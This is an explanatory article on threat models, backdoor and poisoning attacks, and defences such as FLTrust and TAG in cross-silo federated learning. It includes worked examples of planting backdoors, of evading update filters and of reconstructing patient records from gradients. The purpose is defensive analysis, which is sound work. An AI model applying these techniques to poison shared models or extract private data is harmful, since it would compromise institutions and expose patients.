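# Threat models with a trusted aggregation server in cross-silo federated learning

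## What are federated learning, backdoor attacks and threat models?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several owners hold and do not want to pool. Each owner, called a client, trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting change to a central aggregation server, which combines the changes into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) coined the term for training on mobile phones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) widened it to include groups of organisations, and lists proposed uses in drug discovery, reinsurance and the mining of health records. Federated learning is called cross-silo when the clients are a few identifiable institutions, such as hospitals or banks, and cross-device when they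 are very many phones.

In federated learning, each client keeps its raw data, so nobody else can check what data its contribution came from. A dishonest client can exploit this to plant hidden behaviour in the shared model. Most proposed defences run on the server. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a software suite for testing such attacks, implements 17 defences, 16 of which run there. Nearly all this work therefore depends on the server being trustworthy.

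### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them. A round starts when the server picks the clients that will take part and sends each of them the current global model. Every client trains that model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which moves the parameters in small steps towards fewer errors on batches of examples. After one or more passes through its data, the client subtracts the parameters it received from the parameters it now has. The difference is its update, and the client sends it to the server. The server averages the updates, adds the average to the global model, and begins the next round with the result:

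$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t + \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\Delta_k^t, \qquad \Delta_k^t = \theta_k^t - \theta^t$$

Here $\theta^t$ is the global model in round $t$, $\theta_k^t$ is client $k$'s model after training, $\Delta_k^t$ is its update, and $K$ is the number of clients in the round. The weights $p_k$ add up to 1. The server's learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the global model moves; at $\eta = 1$ the new global model is the weighted average of the clients' models. In federated averaging, the original algorithm of McMahan and colleagues, each client's weight is its share of the training examples.

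For example, suppose three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records train a model with a single parameter, currently 2.0, and a learning rate of 1. After training, their values are 2.4, 1.8 and 2.1, so their updates are +0.4, −0.2 and +0.1. Weighted by records, the average update is 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the new global value is 2.04. With equal weights, the average update is 0.1 and the new value is 2.1.

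The choice between these weights affects security because the server cannot count the records. If the smallest hospital claims 9,100 records instead of 100, its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.91 and the global value becomes about 2.36, close to the 2.4 that hospital computed alone. Dao and colleagues use equal weights for this reason. However, equal weights do not cap any client's influence. If the first hospital reports an update of +4 instead of +0.4, the global value becomes 3.3 under equal weights.

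Averaging the parameters of separately trained models does not obviously give a working model. McMahan and colleagues tried it on two models that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was bad when the two had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either model. Clients in a federated round also start from the same parameters, which the server has just sent them.

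Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client's records look like a random draw from all clients' combined data, and non-IID otherwise. For example, a children's hospital and a cardiac clinic hold non-IID data. Avent and colleagues think client data are almost never IID in practice. When data are non-IID, honest clients' updates differ from each other, sometimes a lot, so an unusual update is weak evidence of an attack.

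### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that makes a model give an attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and behave normally on the rest. The idea predates its use against federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model. They trained a classifier of US road signs that classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on ordinary images dropped by less than 1%. A customer who tests such a model on held-out images will find nothing wrong, because none of them shows the sticker.

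Gu and colleagues explain how one model can do both jobs by imagining two networks side by side. One classifies the sign, the other detects only the sticker, and the second network's output takes over when a sticker is present. An attacker cannot add a second network to a design that the customer has fixed, but training on a mixture of correctly labelled signs and stickered signs with the wrong label encodes both functions in the same parameters.

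The sticker is an artificial trigger, which somebody adds to the input. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced the semantic backdoor, which responds to a feature that the input already has. Its examples include an image classifier that labels all purple cars as birds and a keyboard model that completes certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. Because nobody has to alter the input, users can trigger the backdoor without knowing that it exists.

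The boundary between semantic and pixel-pattern backdoors is not sharp. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also count a special hat that only the attacker owns as semantic, because no one edits the digital image. By that test, a real Post-it on a real stop sign would be semantic too, although they class *BadNets* under pixel patterns. It is more useful to ask whether someone must add the feature or whether it occurs on its own. The 2025 attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, defines backdoor poisoning by a pattern that the attacker adds to both training and test samples, which covers the sticker but not the purple cars. Defences can also miss features that occur on their own. According to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, Neural Cleanse, a method for finding backdoors, works only on pixel patterns in image classifiers with a limited number of classes.

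### Untargeted poisoning

In untargeted poisoning, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy or stop training from converging, rather than plant a backdoor. The worst case is often called a Byzantine attack, after the distributed computing term for a component that may output anything.

Accuracy tests can in principle reveal this kind of damage. But Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) caution in *Back to the Drawing Board* that if an attack lowers a handwriting model's accuracy from 85% to around 80%, an operator with no benchmark for the task may believe that 80% is the best the data allow. A backdoor is even harder to notice because it need not change the model's accuracy.

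Some attacks fall between targeted and untargeted. Gu and colleagues describe earlier work on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data made a model misclassify one whole class 99% of the time. That attack had a specific target, but any decent validation set would have exposed it. Avent and colleagues treat the two types as ends of a continuum, and note that a backdoor triggered by a feature present in every test input amounts to an untargeted attack.

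Much of the theory of robust aggregation (rules that limit or discard unusual updates) is about whether training converges when some clients are Byzantine. A model can converge and still contain a backdoor, so defenders can't rely on these convergence guarantees to prevent one.

### Why one score is not enough

Evaluations of backdoor defences rest on two measurements. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Suppose an attack on an undefended model and on three defended ones had these results, which are invented:

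| Invented example | Main-task accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92% | 96% |
| Defence A | 91% | 94% |
| Defence B | 61% | 3% |
| Defence C | 90% | 5% |

Defence C is the best choice when accuracy and ASR are considered together. Defence A has the highest accuracy but does almost nothing. Although B has the lowest ASR, its model gets four in ten ordinary inputs wrong. A server could match B's ASR by discarding every update it receives, but the model would then never learn anything.

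ASR also needs a baseline, because a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's output by mistake. Dao and colleagues tested IBA, an attack that computes its trigger to suit the model, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The ASR reached 60% before any malicious client had begun to poison the model.

ASR changes from round to round, so the result depends on when it is measured. *FedBAP* (2025), which proposes a defence, reports the average and maximum over the last 20 rounds. Dao and colleagues average over the last 30 rounds of the attack, record the peak, and count how many rounds after the attack the ASR stays above 50%. In one of their CIFAR-10 results, a fixed-pattern backdoor had an average ASR of 11.3% but a peak of 100% under robust learning rate, a rule that reverses the direction of suspect updates. They separately measure how much a defence reduces accuracy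 by training with the defence on and no attacker present.

### Data poisoning and model poisoning

An attacker at a client can use data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning the attacker changes only the client's training data, and the client's software then computes an update from that data as prescribed. In model poisoning the attacker also controls the training, or directly alters the update before the client sends it. Both methods can be used for targeted or untargeted attacks. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted their backdoors by model poisoning, and Shejwalkar and colleagues built untargeted attacks using only wrong labels, although *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of poisoning attacks and defences in federated learning, describes data poisoning as mostly targeted and model poisoning as mostly untargeted.

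Model poisoning is at least as strong as data poisoning, because an attacker who controls the update can send any update that a poisoned dataset would produce. The attacker can also send updates that training on real inputs cannot produce. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No choice of data will make that gradient 50, but a model poisoner can write 50 into the update. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is provably stronger, though they knew of no formal proof.

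Model poisoning can require far fewer compromised participants than data poisoning. In a simulated word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor with model poisoning, and 400 with data poisoning. This was a large cross-device system, and there is no reason to expect the same fiftyfold difference among ten banks. For the attacker, data poisoning has the practical advantage of requiring no control over the client's software.

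### The parts of a threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, what the attacker can do, and which parties everyone trusts. Shejwalkar and colleagues organise theirs by objective, knowledge and capability, and NIST uses much the same three headings. The trusted parties tend to get a sentence somewhere nearby, easy to skip. Here is a complete example for ten banks that jointly train a fraud detector, with an attacker inside one of them:

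| Part | Entry in the example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The shared model passes one particular type of fraudulent payment as legitimate and stays accurate on everything else |
| Knowledge | The current global model and the attacker's own bank's data; neither the other banks' updates nor the server's defence |
| Capability | Full control of training and updates at one bank, in every round; no access to the server or to the other nine banks |
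| Trusted parties | The server, which applies the averaging rule and the defence faithfully and may see each bank's update; the other nine banks, which train honestly |

The attacker's goal here is a semantic backdoor, and the capability is model poisoning. If the attacker could only falsify payment records, the capability would be limited to data poisoning. The attacker might also know less, since someone with access to a database does not necessarily see the model. An attacker with full control of a client does see the model, because the server sends it to the client. Avent and colleagues add that a careful capability entry should specify whether several malicious clients can coordinate, how often they take part, and whether they can change the attack during training.

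The threat models in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan et al.) and *BackFed* (Dao et al.) give attackers similar powers but differ in what the server can see. In both, the attackers control the data, training and updates of a few clients but cannot tamper with the aggregation. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* assumes secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot examine any single client's contribution. *BackFed* assumes "a trustworthy server with full visibility into unencoded client updates". Every defence that compares clients' updates and discards the suspicious ones depends on this visibility.

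## What is the server trusted to do?

A trusted server can mean three different things. It can mean correct execution, where the server computes the aggregate and runs the defence exactly as the members agreed. It can mean discretion, where the server may look at each client's update and will not misuse what it sees. Or it can mean that the server holds clean reference data, a small set of unpoisoned examples against which it can check what the clients send. Correct execution and discretion depend on how the operator behaves, but even an honest operator may have no reference data.

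An honest server follows the protocol and does not try to learn about the clients' data from their updates. An honest-but-curious server also follows the protocol, but does try to learn about the data. A malicious server may deviate from the protocol, for example by skipping the filter, favouring one client, or writing a backdoor into the global model, so defences that run on the server cannot be relied on.

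A curious server follows the protocol but tries to learn about members' private data from their updates. This reduces the members' privacy but does not affect the server's ability to filter out backdoored updates. Members can hide their individual updates with secure aggregation, but then the server can no longer compare them to detect backdoors.

Papers use the word "honest" in different ways. *G2uardFL* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) calls its server honest because it does not intend to leak client information through model weights. In *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (2024), "honest" means following the protocol, and the term also applies to clients. A client that poisons its data but otherwise follows the protocol is "honest-but-malicious". An honest-but-curious server is honest in this second sense, so a reader who sees the word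 in a threat model still has to check what the server may do with the updates.

### What published defences require

Four defences rely on the server in ways similar, but not identical, to BackFed, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues. G2uardFL groups clients by features of their models and drops the groups it judges malicious. XMAM (Zhang, Hei and colleagues, 2022) feeds the same matrix of numbers, which may be random, into every client's model and discards the models whose outputs look abnormal. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) scores each update by comparing it with one the server computes itself. *Trusted Aggregation (TAG)* (Lavond, Cheng and Li, 2024) compares the outputs of the clients' models with those of a model known to be clean.

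| Work | Correct execution | What the server sees | Data the server needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackFed, Dao and colleagues | Server is "trustworthy" | Every update, unencoded | None |
| G2uardFL, Yu and colleagues | Server is honest and alone runs the defence | Every client's weights and update, in every round | None |
| XMAM, Zhang and colleagues | Server is the only defender | The global model and every update | None; an arbitrary matrix is enough |
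| FLTrust, Cao and colleagues | Attacker does not compromise the server | The global model and every update | About 100 clean, labelled examples |
| TAG, Lavond and colleagues | Server applies the filter | Every client's model, which it runs on clean data | A small clean dataset and a model trained on it |

All five need the server to execute correctly and see individual contributions. BackFed also lets the server change how clients train. In a hospital consortium, this would be a large concession because every member would have to run training code that the operator chose.

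The main disagreement is about whether the server should hold reference data. Dao and colleagues argue that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning, and Yu and colleagues argue much the same. This is too strong, because no client discloses anything if the operator produces the data itself. Zhang and colleagues make a better, practical objection that clean data may be hard to obtain or fabricate in finance and digital health. Most defences do not need such data. Of the nine earlier defences that Yu and colleagues tabulate, only FLTrust needs real data on the server, while DeepSight generates random inputs.

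Reference data can replace the assumption that most clients are honest. A server without its own data can only compare the clients with one another, so it has to treat the majority as normal. Zhang and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the clients are malicious, and note that this assumption is common when the server has no dataset. In FLTrust, the server uses reference data to judge the clients' updates. On handwritten digits, Cao and colleagues found that FLTrust's error rate with up to 90% of the clients malicious stayed close to that of training with no attack and no defense.

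### FLTrust: scoring updates against the server's own

In FLTrust the server behaves partly like a client. It holds a small clean dataset, the root dataset, and in each round it trains the current global model on that dataset to get an update of its own, $\Delta_0$. It then gives every client $k$ a trust score $s_k$ and combines the updates:

$$s_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle \Delta_k, \Delta_0 \rangle}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert\, \lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_j} \sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\, \Delta_k$$

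The fraction in the trust score is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the server's. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The server sets negative values to zero, which removes those clients from the round. It also rescales every client's update to the length of its own update, so no client gains influence by sending a large one. The server uses its own update as the reference for direction and length but does not include it in the average.

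Suppose a model has two parameters, the server's own update is (1, 0), and three hospitals report these invented updates:

| Hospital | Update | Length | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| B | (1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |
| C, malicious | (−6, 8) | 10 | −0.6 | 0 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

A plain average would be (−1.33, 2.33), mostly because of C's update. FLTrust gives that update zero weight, so the result is (0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8)) / 1.4, or about (0.71, 0).

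If C sends (6, 8) instead, its update agrees with the server's on the first parameter, so its cosine and its score are both 0.6. The aggregate becomes (0.68, 0.24). The server has cut C's update to a tenth of its length, but C still holds 30% of the total weight and has moved the second parameter. FLTrust limits what such a client can do in one round but does not exclude it.

Both the clipping and the rescaling are necessary. Cao and colleagues removed each in turn on a version of the digit task with non-IID clients. The full method has an error rate of 5% on this task without attacks. Without clipping, the error rate was 28% with no attacker present and at least 90% under every attack. Without rescaling, an attack that enlarges backdoored updates raised the error rate to 94%. The server also still needs the clients, because a model that Cao and colleagues trained on the root dataset alone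 got 21% of the digits wrong.

The main evidence that FLTrust defends against backdoors comes from the same attack with enlarged updates. On CIFAR-10, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, the attack's ASR was 100% under plain averaging and 96% under the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. It was 2% under FLTrust, and the model's error rate was 18%, compared with 16% for undefended training without an attack.

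The medical results are less clear. Cao and colleagues divided CH-MNIST, a set of 5,000 tissue images from colorectal cancer patients, among 40 clients, 8 of them malicious. Under plain averaging, the backdoor reached an ASR of only 20%. FLTrust reduced this to 3%, but the median reduced it to 1% and also had a lower error rate, 11% against 14%. Root data therefore gave no extra protection against the backdoor on this task. They did help against untargeted poisoning, where one attack raised the median's error to 44% but FLTrust's to only 13%.

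### TAG: filtering clients by their models' outputs

The "trusted" in Trusted Aggregation refers to a model that Lavond and colleagues call the trusted user. It is the current global model after further training on a small dataset known to be clean. In *Lecture 20*, Li's (2022) slides on an earlier version of the method, the server collects this data. In the experiments, the trusted user doesn't contribute to the global model and is used only to estimate how much one round of honest training can change a model's outputs.

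TAG rests on an observation about those outputs. For each input a classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. Lavond and colleagues found that backdoored and clean models differ in their scores, most strongly for the class that the attacker wants the model to output. In each round the server therefore does the following:

1. It runs the global model, every client's model and the trusted model on the clean data, and records their scores for each class.
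2. For each class, it measures how far the distribution of a client's scores lies from the distribution of the global model's scores. The experiments use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0 to 1.
3. It keeps each client's largest distance over all classes, since a backdoor may show in only one of them.
4. It finds the trusted model's largest distance in the same way and multiplies it by a factor of at least 1. The product is the threshold.
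5. It excludes every client above the threshold and aggregates the rest.

In symbols, client $k$ stays in the round if

$$\max_c D\big(o_c^{(k)}, o_c^{(G)}\big) \le \lambda \max_c D\big(o_c^{(T)}, o_c^{(G)}\big)$$

where $o_c$ stands for the scores for class $c$, $G$ for the global model, $T$ for the trusted model, $D$ for the distance and $\lambda$ for the factor.

In an invented example, the trusted model's distances for three classes are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.08. With a factor of 2, the threshold is twice the largest distance, or 0.20. A client with distances 0.12, 0.09 and 0.15 stays, but one with 0.07, 0.41 and 0.05 is removed because 0.41 exceeds the threshold, even though the client is close to the global model on the other two classes.

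The factor is there because the trusted model is a single honest participant, and some other honest client will usually have moved further. Lavond and colleagues show that if honest clients' distances follow a uniform distribution, the right factor lies on average between 1 and 2, though they acknowledge that the distances may not be uniform. In their main experiments on image datasets, they used 2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 1.1 for STL10. Because the distance cannot exceed 1, a server using a factor of 2 can exclude nobody whenever the trusted model's own distance is above 0.5.

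A threshold from one round alone is also unstable, and an attacker can pass it by chance. TAG therefore averages the threshold over recent rounds, but starts only after it has reached its minimum. Li explains that distances fall quickly in the first few rounds, so an ordinary moving average stays too high for too long and lets malicious models through.

Lavond and colleagues tested TAG with the same malicious clients in every round, who supplied 10%, 20% or 40% of the updates. TAG stopped the backdoors at all three levels without much loss of accuracy. The median and the trimmed mean, which drops the extreme values of each parameter before averaging, failed to do this, and FLTrust at best delayed the attack.

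This result does not necessarily contradict the 2% that Cao and colleagues report for FLTrust on CIFAR-10, because the experiments differ in several ways. Cao and colleagues tested an attack that enlarges its updates, which rescaling directly counters. Lavond and colleagues tested one attack that splits the trigger among several clients and another that confines the backdoor to parameters that honest clients seldom change. Their clients also made ten passes over their data per round, while Cao and colleagues' clients took a single training step. Lavond and colleagues think FLTrust failed because the backdoor is only a small part of a malicious client's training, so the client's update points in much the same direction as an honest one. This explanation is plausible and matches the second version of hospital C above, but the experiments do not separate it from the other differences.

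TAG has a corresponding weakness, because two models with quite different parameters can give similar outputs. Lavond and colleagues concede that a defence based on updates might catch a malicious model that TAG misses. They saw no such case, but suggest using TAG with other filters.

### Where would a hospital consortium get clean data?

Cao and colleagues expect the operator to make the root dataset by hand, for example by having Google employees type on the company's keyboard app or by hiring workers to label digits. The labour is cheap for a dataset of 100 examples.

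Tissue images are harder for the operator to obtain, since they come from patients and need a pathologist to label them. A consortium could ask each of ten hospitals for ten images. The operator would then hold patient data, which the members set up the federation to avoid, and a compromised hospital would supply a tenth of the data the server uses to evaluate that hospital's updates. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand a poisoned root dataset, and they name an insider as one possible cause. They propose that the provider's own employees create and label the data, but the provider would still need patient images and a pathologist.

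The members could instead appoint one hospital as the reference, a role that TAG's trusted user would fit easily, but everything would then depend on that hospital being clean. Or the operator could use a public dataset, which no member controls, but its images may come from different scanners, laboratories and kinds of patients than the members' own. The difficulty remains, and *TriGuard FL* (2026) includes dependence on external validation data among the practical requirements it uses to compare federated learning frameworks.

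Cao and colleagues measured what happens when the root data are unrepresentative. They kept the root dataset at 100 examples and drew a growing share of them from a single class. These are FLTrust's error rates, with no attacker and with an attack optimised against FLTrust:

| Share of root data from one class | CH-MNIST, no attack | CH-MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
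|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 10% | 13% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 11% | 14% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 13% | 89% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 13% | 89% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 89% | 89% | 90% | 90% |

Moderate imbalance does little harm, but with greater imbalance the method can fail suddenly. On CIFAR-10, at a share of 80%, the model does no better than guessing among ten classes, even with no attacker present. The CH-MNIST result is more worrying for an operator because at 60% the model's accuracy looks normal when nobody attacks it, so ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal that the protection against this attack has gone.

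The attack success rate (ASR) stayed low in all these conditions. On CH-MNIST, the backdoor attack that enlarges its updates never succeeded on more than 6% of its inputs. With the most biased root data, the attack's ASR was 1%, but the model misclassified 89% of ordinary images.

These tests varied only the mix of classes, and even the biased root datasets came from the same pool of images as the clients' data. Lavond and colleagues report that TAG is stable when the trusted data are small or have imbalanced classes. Neither set of experiments covers trusted data that differ from the members' data in other ways, such as a public dataset from a different scanner.

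FLTrust's mathematical guarantee does not cover it either. Cao and colleagues prove that the distance between the learned model and the best possible one stays bounded for any number of malicious clients, provided that the root dataset and every client's data come from the same distribution. They also assume a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), which neural networks don't have. The bound contains a factor that grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples, so it is very loose for a network with hundreds of thousands of parameters and 100 root images.

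An unrepresentative reference also harms honest members. Suppose the root data come from adults and one member is a children's hospital. The hospital's update may be nearly at right angles to the server's, and FLTrust will then give it almost no weight in every round. The shared model will learn little about children, even though nobody has attacked it and the server has done what the members asked.

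### Three cases that test the definitions

Suppose one of the ten banks in the earlier fraud-detection example also runs the server. The threat model assumed that the server was trusted and that an attacker was inside one bank, but these assumptions are no longer independent. If the attacker is inside the bank that runs the server and can reach the machine, the server is malicious and the defence is useless. If the attacker controls only that bank's training data, the server may still run correctly.

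Even with no attacker, the bank that operates the server has a motive to study its competitors' updates, which would make the server honest-but-curious. That bank is also the obvious source of reference data. If it supplied that data, FLTrust would weight the other banks by how closely their updates agree with a competitor's.

In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan call a trusted central server a strong assumption and allow malicious participants to collude with the server. They assume instead that each pair of participants shares a random seed that nobody else knows, which the participants use to generate correlated noise.

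A thief can also copy the updates stored on an honest operator's server. The server has executed correctly and misused nothing, so it is still honest by the definitions above, but the members have lost the confidentiality they wanted from it. A threat model therefore needs a separate entry for whether outsiders can get in, because discretion describes only the operator's conduct.

The theft does not change the global model, but a later attacker can use the stolen information. Cao and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows only the malicious clients' data and updates from one who also knows everyone else's, and the untargeted attacks they study are stronger with the fuller knowledge. Deleting each update after aggregation would limit how much can be stolen, but some defences need a history. G2uardFL, for instance, combines its assessment of a client in each round with earlier assessments,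 so an operator who uses it should find out which records the defence needs.

Finally, a server that is honest and secure, and computes the agreed rule correctly, can still return a corrupted result if the defence is badly set. For example, ten hospitals might use a trimmed mean, which drops the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. If seven honest hospitals send 0 and three malicious ones send 60, the result with $k = 3$ is 0. With $k = 2$, one malicious value is among the six that remain, and the result is 10.

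Correct execution therefore means that the server applies the rule as configured. A sound configuration is a further assumption, and a demanding one, because $k$ must be at least the number of malicious clients, which the server does not know in the threat models of FLTrust, G2uardFL and XMAM. When Cao and colleagues compared FLTrust with the trimmed mean, they set $k$ to the exact number of attackers, which they note gave the trimmed mean an advantage. TAG's factor raises the same problem. If the trusted model's distance is 0.10, TAG keeps an honest hospital with a distance of 0.15 when the factor is 2 but excludes it when the factor is 1.1. Lavond and colleagues used both values.

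## Can backdoors be detected if the server may not see the updates?

Institutions may refuse to show the server their updates, because an update can reveal the patient or customer records used to compute it. Secure aggregation hides the updates, but it also blocks FLTrust, TAG and similar defences. Several designs are meant to provide both privacy and backdoor detection. Each requires the members to trust a party other than the server, such as a second operator or a chip manufacturer.

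### Reconstructing records from an update

Clients compute their updates from their records by a known procedure, so an observer who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct the records. The simplest case is a network whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives every input value. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes on the result only if it is positive. If only one record $x$ activates the neuron, the gradient is $c\,x$ for the weights and $c$ for the bias, where $c$ measures how strongly the loss depends on that neuron. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives $x$ exactly.

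When several records activate the same neuron, their gradients add up, and dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives a weighted average of the records. Suppose a batch holds two patients, A (age 60, blood pressure 140) and B (age 40, blood pressure 120). One neuron responds only to A, with $c = 0.1$. Its weight gradients are 6 and 14 and its bias gradient is 0.1, so division recovers 60 and 140. Another neuron responds to both, with $c = 0.2$ for A and 0.3 for B. Its gradients are 24, 64 and 0.5, so division gives an age of 48 and a blood pressure of 128, which match neither patient. But the server now knows A's record and can run it through its own copy of the model to compute A's share of these gradients, which is 12, 28 and 0.2. Subtracting that share leaves 12, 36 and 0.3, and division then recovers B's record.

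The attack in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) repeats this subtraction until no neuron isolates a new record. To find each record's label, the server tries every label and keeps the one that reproduces the observed bias gradient. No label does this for a blend of records, so the server can also tell blends from real records. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a passive server recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128. An earlier single-round attack recovered about half of a batch of 100, even though its server had altered the model.

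These numbers come from a setting that favours the attack. The clients returned the gradient of one batch, whereas in federated averaging they take several training steps before reporting. The network had two layers, with 1,000 neurons in the first, and its parameters were still random, although the abstract describes an "honestly trained network". When a federation trains from scratch, its parameters are random only at the start. Many image classifiers also begin with a convolutional layer, which the basic method doesn't cover. The fully connected case is closer to what a bank might use on transaction tables, and there the attack recovered all 64 records in a batch from a tabular dataset.

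Other attacks work under other conditions. *GUIDE* (2025) cites successful reconstruction from federated averaging, and *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists attacks that accumulate information over several rounds or expose text from language models. A hospital therefore has good reason to hide its update from the operator, even if nobody has shown how much of the hospital's data an attacker could recover.

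### Secure aggregation with pairwise masks

In the most common form of secure aggregation, every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, the mask. One of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Here three clients hold the updates 4, 7 and 1, and the masks are 5 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 3 for B and C:

| Client | Update | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 +2 | 11 |
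| B | 7 | −5 +3 | 5 |
| C | 1 | −2 −3 | −4 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 11, 5 and −4. The masks cancel when it adds these values, so it learns the sum, 12, and nothing else about the updates. Real protocols use a separate mask for every parameter and draw it from a range so large that a masked update looks like random noise.

The masks cancel only if everyone reports. If C loses its connection after A and B have sent their values, the server gets 16 instead of 11, because the masks shared with C remain in the sum. In the standard protocol, which Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, clients hold pieces of one another's secrets so that the rest can remove a missing client's masks. *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) says that the setup for this protocol takes four rounds of messages and that clients must repeat it in every training round. The paper's own protocol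 needs one setup for the whole training, but adds intermediate servers between the clients and the aggregator.

A sum can still reveal information about individual updates. A can subtract its own 4 and learn that B and C together contributed 8, and if A and B pool their values, they learn C's update. The reconstruction attack may also work on the sum itself. If ten hospitals each return the gradient of a batch of 12 records, the average of their gradients equals the gradient of one batch of 120, which is within the range that Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi handled. They did not test this case. If it worked, the attack would expose patients even though the server would not learn which hospital a record came from.

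### Why the server can no longer compare updates

Suppose B is malicious and its update is 70 instead of 7. B sends 68 after masking, which stands out only because the example uses small masks. With masks from a large range, 68 is as likely as any other value. The server sees that the sum has risen to 75, but three honest clients with updates of 25 would produce the same sum. A careful attacker would also keep the sum within its usual range.

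Defenses that inspect individual updates cannot work if the server cannot see them. FLTrust computes a cosine for each update, TAG runs the client models, and a median needs the separate values. Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that secure aggregation makes their attack easier because the server can neither detect anomalous updates nor trace them to a participant. They allowed that future systems might detect anomalies without compromising privacy. Robust aggregation rules still typically assume access to raw or lightly processed updates, as *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) notes.

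The main ways to combine privacy with some check on the updates differ in what the check can examine and in whom the members must trust:

| Approach | What the check can examine | What members trust instead of a single server |
|---|---|---|
| Norm proofs | Whether each update's length is within a bound | The cryptographic proof |
| Encrypted computation on several servers | Comparisons between updates | At least one of the server operators |
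| Trusted execution environments | Every client's whole model, inside protected hardware | The chip and its manufacturer |
| Tests on partial aggregates | Sums over groups of clients | Fellow group members, and a clean majority of groups |

### Norm proofs and encrypted computation

A client can attach a zero-knowledge proof that the norm (length) of its update is within a bound. The proof reveals nothing else about the update to the server. With a bound of 10, client B could not produce a valid proof for an update of 70, but it could for −10, because the proof does not restrict the update's direction. Norm proofs therefore limit how far one client can move the model in a round, but they do not distinguish a backdoored update of ordinary length from an honest one.

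*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes RoFL, EIFFeL and ACORN as systems that enforce such bounds under secure aggregation. In its measurements, RoFL needed 278 seconds and 0.8 GB of communication for a model with 62,000 parameters, and 79 minutes and 11.4 GB for one with 818,000.

PRoVeFL supports more demanding aggregation rules by dividing the work among two or more servers. The clients encrypt their updates with a scheme that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and they multiply every value by a common secret factor. The servers calculate the comparisons a rule needs and jointly decrypt only those results. For a trimmed mean with the updates 4, 7 and 1 and a secret factor of 3, the decrypted differences are −9 (first minus second), 9 (first minus third) and 18 (second minus third). The servers use these differences to rank the clients, then trim and average the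 encrypted values. They also check one another's calculations, and an honest server that finds an error stops the round by withholding its part of the decryption.

The cost depends on the rule and on the number of clients. Kasyap and colleagues report this much communication for two servers and a model with 100,000 parameters:

| Rule | 10 clients | 200 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bound | 0.005 GB | 0.005 GB |
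| FLTrust | 0.026 GB | 0.527 GB |
| Trimmed mean | 0.061 GB | 5.924 GB |
| Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours | 0.110 GB | 26.180 GB |

Krum and the trimmed mean compare clients in pairs, so they need much less computation with ten institutions than with a large number of clients. PRoVeFL needed about one second and 16 MB for a model with 818,000 parameters, a large improvement over RoFL. However, the experiments ran on one machine, and this was the largest model tested, while ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has about 25 million parameters.

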